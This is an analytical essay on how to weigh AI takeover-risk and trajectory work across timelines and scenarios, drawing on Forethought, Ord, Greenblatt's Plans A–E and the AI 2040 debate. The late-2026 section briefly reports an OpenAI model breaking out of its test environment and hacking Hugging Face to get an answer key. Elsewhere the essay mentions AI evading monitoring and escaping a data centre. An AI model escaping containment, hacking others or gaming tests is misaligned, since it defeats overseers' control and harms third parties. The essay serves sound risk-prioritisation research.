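Both authors initially expected the future to be better in longer timelines, because short ones seemed chaotic. Making the estimates changed their minds, mainly because they hadn't fully appreciated how much more likely Chinese dominance becomes with time. They also warned that a slightly different model, or "creating these estimates on a different day", could easily put 2027 first. They considered the figures less important than the general lesson that a comparison of timelines has to include the value of the future as well as the reduction in risk.

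The individual factors support their warning. In Taylor's estimates, 2035 beats 2027 by 31%, but the factors for power and other catastrophes account for only about 4%. In MacAskill's, they account for about 6% out of 56%. The rest comes from the estimates for good values and for reflection. Taylor described her estimates as illegible guesses, and MacAskill was particularly unsure about reflection. If he had given reflection the same chance of going well in 2027 as in 2035, his break-even ratio would fall from 1.56 to 1.30.

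Their agreement that 2035 comes first is also weak evidence, because they worked on the note together and MacAskill credits Taylor with one of the arguments he used. But Taylor's multiplier for 2035 is four times MacAskill's, mostly because she gives good-enough values a 65% chance and he gives them 19.5%. This gap doesn't matter when choosing a date for takeover work, because a factor common to the dates cancels out of their ratio. It would matter when choosing between takeover work and trajectory work, because a lower multiplier leaves more room for improvement.

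MacAskill's low values also make his ratio more sensitive to the assumption that a future under AI control is worth zero. If such a future were worth 0.02 on the same scale, the stakes would fall by 0.02 at every date, raising Taylor's break-even ratio from 1.31 to 1.34 and MacAskill's from 1.56 to about 2.0.

### Different advice from the same stakes

The value of preventing a takeover in 2035 is the same whoever prevents it, but people and organisations differ in how much risk they can remove at each date. The risk reductions in this table are invented, and the last two columns apply the published break-even ratios.

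| | Reduction in 2027 | Reduction in 2035 | Ratio | Better date (Taylor, 1.29) | Better date (MacAskill, 1.54) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced safety researcher | 0.020 points | 0.010 points | 2.0 | 2027 | 2027 |
| Policy adviser | 0.014 points | 0.010 points | 1.4 | 2027 | 2035 |
| Large funder | 0.005 points | 0.010 points | 0.5 | 2035 | 2035 |

Forethought thinks researchers and policymakers who already know the field well could plausibly pass the test for 2027. They can start at once, and in that scenario the field would be short of skilled people rather than money. Tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend usefully with little time to start projects or train new staff.

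Funders have better options if AI arrives later. They can pay for new organisations and research programmes, and a slower takeoff might give them a long period in which to use reliably controllable, human-level AI systems for research. They could add thousands of these without recruiting or training each one. The note therefore recommends that funders concentrate on scenarios closer to 2035.

The funding and staff available for this work can also grow in the meantime. The effective altruism community, which supplies much of both, has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. At that rate, its resources would grow two- to sixfold between 2027 and 2035. But governments and companies would probably be spending more by then too. With logarithmic returns, a funder whose resources grow sixfold gains nothing if everyone else's also grow sixfold. Takeover risk is also probably lower on longer timelines,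 so there is less of it to remove.

Trajectory work is worth more when takeover is less likely, because the improvements it aims for matter only if takeover is avoided. Suppose the chance of avoiding takeover is 60% in the 2027 scenario and 85% in the 2045 one (Forethought gives no figures for this). The same improvement is then worth 1.42 times as much in 2045, so 2027 is the better target only if people could achieve an improvement at least 42% larger there.

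Forethought couldn't tell whether the achievable improvement grows or shrinks with time. People will understand the problems better by 2045, because threats such as AI-enabled coups have had detailed public analysis for only a few years. But many people concerned about safety now work at or with the leading AI companies, and they would have much less influence over a government project or a Chinese one. The claim about survival also has an exception, because today's systems learn from human writing and absorb much about human values from it, which may make them unusually safe. AI that arrives soon is more likely to be of this kind. On balance, the note tentatively points people who do trajectory work towards scenarios more than ten years away.

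Trajectory work compares poorly with reducing takeover risk if takeover is nearly certain. *Focusing on Flourishing Even When Survival is Unlikely* considers a 1% chance of survival, at which trajectory work would have to make the future 100 times better to match the gain from removing all the risk (0.01 × 99 = 0.99). The essay concludes that people who think survival is unlikely shouldn't focus on improving the future, even if the best outcomes are hundreds of times better than middling ones.

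Forethought recommends that takeover work focus on scenarios two to ten years from January 2026, and trajectory work on scenarios more than ten years from then. By late 2026, the end of 2027 was little more than a year away, so a new project aimed at a 2027 scenario would have to produce results even faster than assumed in the note.

### Nine arguments about timing

Forethought's note focuses on a few considerations. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* lists nine, most of them about tractability, and sets aside the question of which timelines are most likely.

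| Argument | Favours | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighting: if overall risk is low, much of it comes from AI arriving unusually early | Short | Probability of catastrophe |
| Flourishing futures: the best outcomes may be easier to reach with more time to prepare | Long | Stakes |
| Neglectedness: fewer people will have worked on safety | Short | Tractability |
| Predictability: people can foresee how AI will be built and who will build it | Short | Tractability |
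| Option value: it is easier to switch from short-timeline plans to long ones than the reverse | Short | Tractability |
| Career capital: many people in the field are junior and will gain influence | Long | Tractability |
| Serial dependencies: some work, such as treaties or movement building, needs many steps in order | Long | Tractability |
| Political tractability: a later US administration may be more open to regulation | Long | Tractability |
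| Playing to your outs: if disaster is very likely, the worlds with a real chance of success may be those where AI comes late | Long | Tractability |

Delaney notes that greater Chinese influence could weaken the argument about flourishing futures, as it does in Forethought's estimates.

The firefighting argument is harder to classify than the others because it rests on the exposed loss, not the stakes. Suppose short timelines have a 20% chance and carry a 30% takeover risk, while long timelines have an 80% chance and carry a 5% risk. The overall risk is 10%, and short timelines account for 60% of it. If the stakes are equal and a unit of work removes the same share of the risk in both cases, short timelines get 60% of the weight. If it removes the same number of percentage points in both cases, they get only 20%. The argument therefore needs an assumption about tractability to support any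 allocation of effort.

Firefighting favours the riskier scenario and playing to your outs favours the safer one, but both can follow from the success curve. If work shifts the log-odds equally in both scenarios, it lowers the 30% risk by about 4.4 times as many percentage points as the 5% risk. For a pessimist who puts the risk at 99% in short timelines and 80% in long ones, the same work would lower the risk in long timelines by about 16 times as many points as in short ones. An optimist and a pessimist who disagree only about the level of risk could therefore both be right to choose different dates.

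Delaney found it hard to say how the nine arguments balance out. He thought the case for short timelines was slightly stronger and suggested perhaps focusing on the 30th percentile, a date with a 30% chance that AI will have arrived by then. He called this very simplistic, because in theory people should weigh the effects of their work across all dates. He also thought people should specialise even when they share the same forecast. Staff at AI companies and in key government posts are well placed to work on very short timelines, while school students should think about longer ones. A reader suggested going further by making a table of specific projects against ranges of dates, with a rough estimate of leverage in each cell. The table would also help identify any projects that look good at every date.

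### Planning for a range of dates

Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that choosing between short and long timelines is a mistake for most people. Well-informed experts still disagree, and many are themselves very unsure. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and he gives an 80% chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years from now. On that forecast, Delaney's 30th percentile would fall between 2031 and 2038.

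Even forecasters known for short timelines have wide ranges. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, estimates a 28% chance that AI will first match top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks during the current US presidential term, a 35% chance that it will do so in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. By his estimates, someone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being unprepared.

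Ord warns policymakers against treating uncertainty as permission to believe whichever date suits them, or as a reason to wait until the date is clear. He recommends hedging by putting somewhat more effort into short timelines than their probability alone would justify, because people would be least prepared for them. He thinks governments and universities do too little of this, and that people who already work on AI risk may do too much, although he isn't sure because it is hard to see everything they are working on.

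Uncertainty about timelines reduces the value of long projects less than people often suppose. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have an effect, and that there is about a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives sooner, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have without a deadline. He adds that AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, which makes direct work more valuable today and sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after accounting for timelines.

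The 80% figure is based on the assumption that work is equally valuable whenever AI arrives. If a planner thinks work is three times as valuable in scenarios where AI arrives within five years, those scenarios make up 0.6 of a total weight of 1.4, and the book keeps only 57% of its value.

Comparing forecasts also requires care because Ord's threshold differs from Forethought's. Ord's requires both AI that could take over the world if misaligned and a doubled rate of technological progress. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* thought it plausible that these two points could be years apart. Another replied that AI able to make half of all people unemployable and double technological progress would also speed up research on AI algorithms more than a hundredfold, so any gap would be short.

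### Weighting decisions instead of deadlines

A later proposal, Coefficient Giving's *Timelines to what?*, replaces the arrival date with the dates when people will make the decisions that matter most for how AI turns out. Some of these decisions come before AI reaches a given level and some come after. The proposal uses a division into periods that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt endorsed in conversation, then multiplies each period by a rough estimate of how much a person's work could achieve in it.

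| Period | Share of important decisions | Multiplier | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Coefficient Giving calls the multiplier "leverage", but it represents only neglectedness and tractability. The second column already includes the value of influencing a decision and the probability that the decision falls in that period.

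The post applies these weights to someone considering a two-year master's degree in public policy that starts in January 2027. The degree would make them 40% more effective until the end of 2036 and make no difference after that. By share of decisions alone, starting work immediately scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60, while taking the degree scores 1.4 × 45 = 63. After weighting, the scores are about 87 and 61, so the person should start work.

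The conclusion depends almost entirely on the multiplier for the years before 2029, and any figure above 1.2 is enough to rule out the degree. Coefficient Giving took its multipliers from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and admits that they could be completely wrong. A multiplier above 1 is easier to defend than the specific figure of 3.

### Whether the work transfers

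In a reply to *Broad Timelines*, Greenblatt said that most people should focus on short timelines. He put the chance of fully automated AI research at perhaps 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. He expected work aimed at short timelines to transfer fairly well to longer ones and do little harm there, and work aimed at long timelines to transfer less well to short ones.

Work aimed at short timelines can have the higher expected value even if short timelines are less likely and offer no more leverage, provided that enough more of its value transfers to the other scenario. Suppose short timelines have a 25% chance and long ones 75%, and that a unit of work does one unit of good in the scenario it is aimed at. If work aimed at short timelines keeps 80% of its value in long ones, its expected value is 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.85. If work aimed at long timelines keeps only 20% of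 its value in short ones, its expected value is 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.80. If both kinds of work keep half their value in the other scenario, the long-timeline work is better, at 0.875 against 0.625.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes a similar case to American policymakers. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the consequences could be severe. If it arrives in 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s has only paid early for technical staff, monitoring and ways to test AI systems, all of which remain useful. This argument supports general preparation more than work tailored to 2027. A trained evaluator can learn to test new systems, but a plan that depends on one company's current methods may be useless by 2035.

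Ord's examples also suggest that work suited to one timeline may not fully carry over to another. The kind of AI model that now leads the field did not exist nine years before he wrote, and another nine years could bring different technologies, companies and governments. New research fields and movements take years to grow, so people who put them off until short timelines have been ruled out will start late. Some short-timeline work could even do harm if AI takes longer. For example, people who persuade the public that AI will transform the world by 2027 may find that nobody listens to them in 2035.

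Greenblatt accepts that people working on short timelines should think about such harms, though he expects them to be small. The counterargument he takes most seriously is that much of the effort should go to improving the future, and that this work might have higher leverage in longer timelines. He currently rejects both parts but says he is very uncertain.

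## Changing which scenario occurs

The basic formula assumes that effort doesn't change the probabilities of the scenarios, but some work on AI risk is meant to change them. For example, a campaign for a treaty between the United States and China is meant to make slow, supervised AI development more likely. A planner who weights scenarios only by leverage gives the campaign no credit for changing that probability.

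### The two terms

Let *p*ᵢ be the probability of scenario *i*, and let *v*ᵢ be the expected value of the future there, which is *G* − *r* × *S* in the earlier notation. Over all scenarios, the expected value is

*V* = sum of (*p*ᵢ × *v*ᵢ)

Effort, *E*, can change both factors, so differentiating gives two terms:

**d*V*/d*E* = sum of (*p*ᵢ × d*v*ᵢ/d*E*) + sum of (*v*ᵢ × d*p*ᵢ/d*E*)**

The first term is the gain from improving outcomes within scenarios. If effort changes only the takeover risk, d*v*ᵢ/d*E* is the scenario's leverage, and the term is the basic formula again. The second term is the gain from changing which scenario occurs. Probabilities add up to 1, so whatever one scenario gains, others lose. Moving an amount *δ* of probability from scenario 1 to scenario 2 therefore gains

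*δ* × (*v*₂ − *v*₁)

In the first worked example, if a takeover is worth zero, the expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 in fast takeoff and 0.9 × 130 = 117 in slow takeoff. Moving one percentage point of probability from fast to slow takeoff therefore gains 0.01 × 77 = 0.77. A unit of effort spent within slow takeoff gained 0.091, which was more than the same effort gained within fast takeoff. A project that takes the same effort would match that gain by moving about 0.12 percentage points of probability from fast to slow takeoff.

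Slow takeoff's lower takeover risk accounts for 0.50 of the 0.77 gain per point, and its higher stakes account for the other 0.27. A planner who doubts that slow takeoff leads to a better future can set both stakes to 100. The gain per point then falls to 0.50, the within-scenario unit falls to 0.07, and the project has to move 0.14 points to match that unit.

Calculating the second term requires a common scale of value for all the scenarios, which leverage doesn't provide. Suppose that, after a fast takeoff, a future with a takeover would be worth −50 instead of 0, and a future without a takeover would be worth 50 instead of 100. The stakes are still 100, so the leverage of fast takeoff doesn't change. But its expected value falls from 40 to −10, and moving a point of probability to slow takeoff now gains 1.27.

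The two terms also affect each other when the changes are large. If a campaign moved ten percentage points of probability from fast to slow takeoff, a unit of work aimed at slow takeoff would be worth 0.104 instead of 0.091, because slow takeoff would be more likely.

### Good to bring about, poor to work in

A scenario can have low leverage because takeover is already very unlikely or very likely. The next table gives three invented scenarios, each with stakes of 100, a takeover worth zero, and a piece of work that lowers the log-odds of takeover by 0.1.

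| | Nearly safe | Open | Nearly lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover risk | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| Expected value | 99 | 50 | 1 |
| Gain from the work, if the scenario occurs | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Gain from moving one point of probability here from "open" | 0.49 | – | −0.49 |

People choosing which scenario to work on should prefer the open one and treat the other two alike, but they should see those two as opposites when choosing which scenario to bring about. This is why Cotton-Barratt and Ord could advise researchers to prepare for fast takeoff while favouring efforts to make takeoff slow.

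The second term doesn't include the probability of the destination scenario, so moving a percentage point of probability to a scenario with a 5% chance is worth as much as moving it to an equally good scenario with a 50% chance. A low starting probability matters only if it makes the point harder to move.

### What effort can move

People can't choose a scenario directly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has written that many people at the company thought the safest combination was short timelines with a slow takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the case for this view. Coordination may be easier now, while a few Western companies lead. Waiting might also build up a "compute overhang", a stock of computing power that developers could suddenly put to use, which would make takeoff faster. Time during takeoff is also more useful than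 time before it, because researchers can study very powerful systems directly.

A commenter objected that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, so a company can choose only whether to accelerate. They compared the two policies in two equally likely worlds:

| Chance of survival | Without acceleration | With acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff is possible and alignment is hard | 1% | 0% |
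| Overhangs matter and alignment is only tricky | 5% | 50% |
| Average | 3% | 25% |

On these figures, acceleration is the better policy unless the chance that we are in the second world is below about 2%. The figures are the commenter's guesses, and nearly all of the result comes from the jump from 5% to 50%.

The commenter defined the worlds by facts about technology that no company can change, so the whole effect of acceleration falls in the first term. A planner who defined the scenarios as fast and slow takeoff would put part of that effect in the second term. Either definition is valid if the planner keeps the same scenarios throughout and counts each gain once.

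People can also disagree about whether a change helps at all. Another commenter guessed that pausing AI development gains six months at the current level of ability and loses three months at a higher one. By that estimate, the pause is worthwhile only if a month during takeoff is worth less than two months now. A third commenter estimated that, for alignment research, a month during takeoff is worth ten months now, which would make the pause a net loss.

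### Greenblatt's plans

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts future scenarios by their level of political will. With more political will, developers have more time for safety work before a rival overtakes them.

| Plan | Political will | What it provides for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years and a slow, controlled takeoff |
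| B | The US government secures a lead | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading AI company is willing to use its lead | 2–9 months |
| D | Very little support within the company | A small internal team with limited computing power |
| E | Almost none | Almost no dedicated effort |

Under Plans C and D, people would have to hand over further work to AI systems quickly, before they could be very confident in those systems. Greenblatt estimates the takeover risk at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. He recommends concentrating on C and D, after weighing the risks against the likelihood of each level of political will, and stresses the role of AI companies' staff and leaders.

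The two terms help explain why Plan A is a poor target for work within a scenario. Suppose, for illustration, that Plan A has a 10% chance of occurring and that the stakes are the same under every plan. A project that removed the entire 7% risk under Plan A would lower the overall takeover risk by 0.7 percentage points. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would lower it by almost as much, 0.68 points.

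Plan D, by contrast, might have a 40% chance, again for illustration. Lowering the risk there by one percentage point would then lower the overall risk by 0.4 points. To get the same reduction by changing the scenario, someone would have to move about 0.6 points of probability from E to A. An engineer at an AI company may have a realistic way to lower the risk within Plan D but no way to change which scenario occurs, while the reverse may be true of a diplomat.

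Greenblatt's advice for Plan E is to build political will, which means the best thing to do in that scenario is to try to move to a better one. This is worthwhile even if it doesn't lead all the way to Plan A. Each of the four steps from E to A lowers the risk by an average of 17 percentage points, so shifting one percentage point of probability up one step lowers the overall risk by about 0.17 points. Persuading a company's leaders to use a few months of their lead for safety is one such step, and is probably far easier than arranging a treaty.

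These calculations assume that political will itself makes the world safer. Some of the gap between 7% and 75% could instead reflect the kind of world in which each plan occurs. Governments that cooperate without much prompting may also be competent regulators, and a world that only just reaches Plan A after a hard campaign may be more fragile. Suppose that, in worlds where a campaign could decide which plan occurs, the risk is 60% under Plan E and 20% under Plan A. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would then reduce overall risk by 0.4 percentage points, not 0.68.

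### The case for an unlikely scenario

In July 2026, Kokotajlo's research group published a scenario in which the world takes the most cooperative path. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* has the subtitle *Plan A* and is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as, at the most basic level, an arms control deal. The agreement has four principles:

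- **Buy time:** governments forbid AI companies to set off a rapid intelligence explosion.
- **Publish research:** companies disclose how they train their systems, so that outsiders can criticise unsafe practices.
- **Spread the technology:** several companies in several countries reach similar levels, so that none has an overwhelming lead.
- **Keep progress reversible:** if the deal fails, governments destroy the computing power that companies added under it.

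The alternatives are labeled with letters, as Greenblatt's plans are, but they don't match his plans exactly. In Plan D, companies race. In Plan C, the United States slows down only as far as its lead over China allows. Plan B adds efforts to hold China back, including sabotage. Plan S shuts AI development down.

The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview from the same month, Kokotajlo put the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even under Plan A, and thought loss of control was more likely than not under current race conditions. If losing control would be catastrophic, the race is at least 35 percentage points riskier than Plan A, so each point of probability moved from the race to Plan A lowers the overall risk by at least 0.35 points. Cutting the risk under Plan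 A from 15% to 14% would lower the overall risk by only 0.05 to 0.2 points, because Plan A probably won't happen.

If a campaign shifts the log-odds of Plan A by a fixed amount, it changes the plan's probability less when the plan is very unlikely, which makes that point harder to move. This table shows the effect of a 0.1 shift in log-odds, using the 35-point difference.

| Chance of Plan A | Rise in that chance | Fall in overall risk |
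|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.48 points | 0.17 points |
| 10% | 0.90 points | 0.32 points |
| 20% | 1.60 points | 0.56 points |

The same campaign is worth more than three times as much at the top of the paper's range as at the bottom. But even at 5%, the low probability alone doesn't rule the plan out as a goal.

The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists Greenblatt as one of six authors. He wrote that Plan A isn't likely to happen but that pushing for something like it seems worthwhile. This is compatible with his earlier advice to concentrate on C and D, since people can work within the likely scenarios and still try to make a better one more likely. He also considers Plan A fairly robust to partial or poor implementation. If so, a campaign that fails to achieve the full agreement may still make a weaker deal more likely and the race less likely.

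A commenter on the AI Futures announcement argued for "playing to our outs" by preparing for a sudden surge of political will. On its own, this is work within a scenario, so a planner has to discount its value by the scenario's low probability. But a finished plan may also make the scenario more likely, because a government in a crisis can adopt it at once.

The evidence that Plan A would be safer includes about ten role-playing exercises in which players started from an informal agreement between the United States and China and had to work out the details. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that these games went much better on average than the roughly 90 that started from a race. In about two of the ten, governments limited computing power without any insight into how companies used it, researchers made little progress on alignment, a new administration removed the limits, and misaligned AI took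 over. In another, the AI was aligned but the American president became a dictator. About ten games run by the people who wrote the plan are weak evidence about the risk under Plan A. They provide no evidence about how likely governments are to agree to it, because they all started with an agreement in place.

### Reactions to Plan A

Critics disputed every factor in the second term. Many doubted that anyone could change the probability. In Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one critic says that China might accept equality with the United States in AI but not a deal that enshrines American superiority, and another says that the United States will insist on staying ahead. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, first thought that the plan needed too many unlikely things to go right, but then decided that this reflected the difficulty of the problem and that the plan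 was the best available. Kokotajlo replies that people in Washington know what is politically feasible now but are bad at predicting what will be feasible in a few years. Mowshowitz makes the same point with the Covid-19 pandemic, when governments quickly adopted lockdowns and payments that had seemed impossible. These examples show that a low probability can rise quickly, but they don't show that a campaign would cause it to rise.

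Others doubted that extra time would make AI much safer. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok asked what anyone could have learned about how to make the 2026 Anthropic model Claude Mythos safe if companies had paused in 2023. In his view, alignment has improved alongside capabilities because customers want reliable products. Nate Soares of MIRI worried instead that alignment is so hard that people working on it with AI would probably converge on wrong answers. For someone who puts the risk at 98% in a race and 90% under Plan A, moving one percentage point of probability from the race to Plan A lowers the total risk by only 0.08 points. Soares still saw value in attempting Plan A, much of it because the attempt might produce evidence that convinced world leaders to switch to Plan S.

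Naam objected that Plan A is a recipe for authoritarianism, though an unintended one. Kokotajlo answers that slower progress and open research make it harder for any one leader or company to gain overwhelming power. The objection concerns *G*, the value of the future without a takeover. If the risk of a takeover is 15% under Plan A and 50% in a race, and a takeover is worth zero, the formula makes Plan A better unless its *G* is less than 59% of the *G* after a successful race (0.5 ÷ 0.85). Naam wouldn't accept the 50%, however, because he thinks a runaway improvement in AI software is unlikely.

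That disagreement about AI itself lies behind much of the debate. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, observed that the two sides hold incompatible views of how fast AI will advance, and he was unsure which was right. If superintelligence is still decades away, Plan A imposes large burdens to prevent something that wasn't going to happen. Buterin suggested that both sides agree in advance on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%. Sceptics could accept this because they don't expect those events to happen, and worried people could accept it because they do. Mowshowitz liked the idea but doubted that anyone would honour the agreement, since people have already crossed many supposed red lines with little reaction.

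Finally, the deal might collapse. Companies could then race with far more computing power than before, which Tom Davidson compares to dry tinder. Kokotajlo considers collapse the second most likely way for Plan A to fail, after regulators wrongly approving a dangerous system. He thinks the world would be no worse off than without a deal, because researchers would have learned more by then. Even if he is wrong, the deal can be worth attempting. Suppose a lasting deal carries a 10% risk, an ordinary race 50%, and a race after a collapse 70%. The deal then lowers the expected risk if its chance of collapsing is less than two-thirds.

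A planner who makes one scenario more likely also has to consider which others become less likely. Campaigning for Plan A would do harm if it drew support from people who would otherwise have achieved Plan S, and Plan S were safer. Kokotajlo prefers Plan A mainly because he expects a shutdown to be unstable, and says he might switch if he became convinced that governments could keep a shutdown agreement for decades.

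### Political will in late 2026

In July 2026, Kokotajlo said that governance was going better than he had expected a year or two earlier. The Trump administration was more willing to restrain AI companies than he had predicted, and members of Congress were discussing loss of control. Mowshowitz wrote that the government's response to Claude Mythos would have sounded fantastical a few months before.

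Kokotajlo also said alignment was going somewhat worse than expected. He cited an incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, in search of an answer key. Both changes strengthen the case for trying to bring about a slowdown, because more political will makes a deal more likely and worse alignment increases the difference in risk between a deal and a race.

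News of this kind changes the probabilities in the first term. Its effect on the second term is less clear, because a scenario can become more likely without becoming easier to influence. If the chance of a deal has risen from 5% to 20%, the log-odds model implies that the same push now changes it more. But if many more people are pushing, each additional campaigner may contribute less.

Smaller measures may also be achievable. Kokotajlo wants the United States to limit the share of computing power that companies use for research, for instance to 20%, with the rest serving customers. On 30 September, a member of the AI Futures Project testified to a Senate subcommittee, and on 18 November the group published a proposal for slowing AI by reallocating computing power. Such a limit would make an unrestricted race less likely and an outcome between a race and Plan A more likely.

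In *AI 2040*, the United States and China begin their deal in 2029. But the AI Futures Project wrote in the title of a forecast published on 10 November that the intelligence explosion looked set for 2027 after all. If that is right, a deal on the original schedule would come too late to prevent it. Cooperation often came late in the group's exercises as well, with leaders agreeing to stop only after an incident such as an AI escaping from a data centre.

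Kokotajlo had already changed his mind about the order of policy steps before this forecast. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, partly because a breakthrough could come before negotiations finish. He expects domestic limits to slow both countries because much of China's progress builds on American progress, although China might catch up slightly at first.

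## Errors that come from a single leverage figure

In the first worked example, fast takeoff had a leverage of 0.06 and slow takeoff 0.13. These figures and the probabilities of the two scenarios are enough to decide where the next unit of effort should go, so a planner may keep the leverage figures and discard the working. This causes problems later, when someone updates a figure, combines it with another estimate or applies it to a different project, because nobody can tell from 0.06 alone what stakes, risk and risk reduction went into it.

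### Counting the risk twice

A planner who inherits a spreadsheet may find that its "stakes" column contains the exposed loss, 60 for fast takeoff and 13 for slow. Multiplying these figures by the absolute risk reductions, 0.0006 and 0.001, gives 0.036 for fast takeoff and 0.013 for slow. Fast takeoff then appears to have almost three times the leverage of slow takeoff, when it actually has less than half as much.

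Fast takeoff still scores higher after weighting by probability, at 0.0108 against 0.0091, so the weighting doesn't correct the mistake. The next table also includes the opposite mistake of multiplying the stakes by the relative reduction.

| Calculation | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes × absolute reduction (correct) | 0.06 | 0.13 | 17% |
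| Exposed loss × absolute reduction | 0.036 | 0.013 | 54% |
| Stakes × relative reduction | 0.1 | 1.3 | 3% |

Counting the risk twice multiplies each scenario's leverage by that scenario's risk. Since the risk is 60% in fast takeoff and 10% in slow takeoff, this favours fast takeoff by a factor of six. Leaving the risk out favours slow takeoff by the same factor.

A planner can catch both mistakes by calculating the gain from a project that removes all the risk. In fast takeoff, that gain should equal the exposed loss, 60. Counting the risk twice gives 60 × 0.6 = 36, and leaving it out gives 100 × 1 = 100.

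A planner can also count the risk twice by moving fast takeoff up the list because it is so dangerous. The figure of 0.06 already includes the 60% risk.

Neglectedness causes a similar error when people score problems informally. A neglected problem remains serious because nobody has dealt with it, and tractable because nobody has taken the easy steps, so a scorer may reward the same fact under importance, tractability and neglectedness. One remedy is to score the importance and tractability of every option as if nobody were working on it, so that neglectedness counts only once. But it is awkward for scorers to ignore something they know. Directly estimating the effect of the next unit of work avoids the problem.

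### Updating in the wrong direction

If new evidence raises the takeover risk in fast takeoff from 60% to 90%, the exposed loss rises by half, from 60 to 90. A planner who has only the figure of 0.06 might also raise it by half, to 0.09, which would increase fast takeoff's share of the weight from 17% to 23%.

If the work shifts the log-odds by the same amount as before, *r* × (1 − *r*) drops from 0.24 to 0.09, so the work reduces the risk by 62.5% less. Leverage then falls instead, to 0.0225, and fast takeoff's share of the weight falls to 7%.

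Which update is right depends on how the work reduces risk:

| Effect of a unit of work | Leverage at 60% risk | Leverage at 90% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the same share of the risk | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Removes the same number of percentage points | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Gives the same push in log-odds | 0.06 | 0.0225 |
| Helps block one of two independent routes to takeover | 0.06 | 0.015 |

The last row assumes that the risk rose because researchers discovered a second route to takeover, which has a 75% chance of succeeding whether or not the first one does. The chance of avoiding takeover falls from 40% to 0.4 × 0.25 = 10%. Work on the first route still lowers the risk from that route by 0.06 points. But in three cases out of four, AI would take over by the second route anyway, so the work lowers the total risk by only a quarter as much as before.

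The effect of an intervention also depends on the starting risk. If the risk in slow takeoff rose from 10% to 30%, the exposed loss would triple, while the same reduction in log-odds would lower the risk by 2.3 times as many percentage points as before. Using the exposed loss to estimate this change would overstate it but get its direction right.

A planner should therefore record the risk, the risk reduction and the reason for expecting that reduction. When new evidence arrives, they can check which of these it affects. For example, if evidence that AI systems can evade monitoring raised the risk to 90% and halved the reduction in log-odds, leverage would fall to about 0.011.

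### Multiplying averages of linked quantities

The stakes and the risk reduction may both depend on something the planner doesn't know. For instance, competent governments could improve the future after a fast takeoff and put safety research to use more quickly. Suppose governments are equally likely to be competent or not. If they are, the stakes are 160 and a unit of work lowers the risk by 0.0011. If they aren't, the figures are 40 and 0.0001.

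The average stakes are 100 and the average reduction is 0.0006, so multiplying the averages gives 0.06. The true expected value is

0.5 × (160 × 0.0011) + 0.5 × (40 × 0.0001) = 0.5 × 0.176 + 0.5 × 0.004 = 0.09

The difference is the covariance of the two quantities, which measures how far they rise and fall together:

**average of the product = product of the averages + covariance**

In each case, the stakes and the reduction are either both above or both below their averages, the stakes by 60 and the reduction by 0.0005. The covariance is therefore 60 × 0.0005 = 0.03.

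The link could also be reversed, because competent governments might already have done the most useful safety work, leaving less for anyone else to achieve. If the higher stakes went with the smaller reduction, the true leverage would be 0.03. The same two averages are therefore compatible with a leverage of 0.03 or 0.09.

The remedy is to estimate each case separately, as with the well-run and badly run worlds earlier. Separate estimates also help with choosing projects. In the example, nearly 98% of the expected value comes from the case with competent governments, so a project that works only with their cooperation loses very little expected value.

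A planner's errors in estimating the stakes and the reduction may be correlated even if the two quantities are unrelated. According to *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, multiplying the parts of an estimate is especially sensitive to correlated errors. An optimist who overstates both the stakes and the reduction by half overstates leverage by 125%. If a planner instead overstates one by half and understates the other by a third, the errors cancel.

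Changing one input at a time is therefore not enough to test an estimate. If the stakes start at 100 and the reduction at 0.0006, raising only the stakes to 160 gives 0.096, and raising only the reduction to 0.0011 gives 0.11. Someone with a high opinion of governments would raise both, which gives 0.176.

### Hiding disagreement

Two planners may both report a leverage of 0.06 for fast takeoff and disagree about almost everything behind it:

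| | Stakes | Absolute risk reduction | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First planner | 200 | 0.0003 | 0.06 |
| Second planner | 50 | 0.0012 | 0.06 |

Leverage is 0.24 if the first planner is right about the stakes and the second about the reduction, but 0.015 if the first is right about the reduction and the second about the stakes. This is a sixteenfold range, and at the top of it fast takeoff has more leverage than slow takeoff. A colleague who sees only the last column can't see this range and might take the matching figures as confirmation.

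The two planners need different evidence. An argument that the stakes after a fast takeoff can't exceed 100 would halve the first planner's figure but leave the second's unchanged. An experiment showing that safety methods work half as well as hoped might halve the second planner's figure, but the first may never have expected much from those methods.

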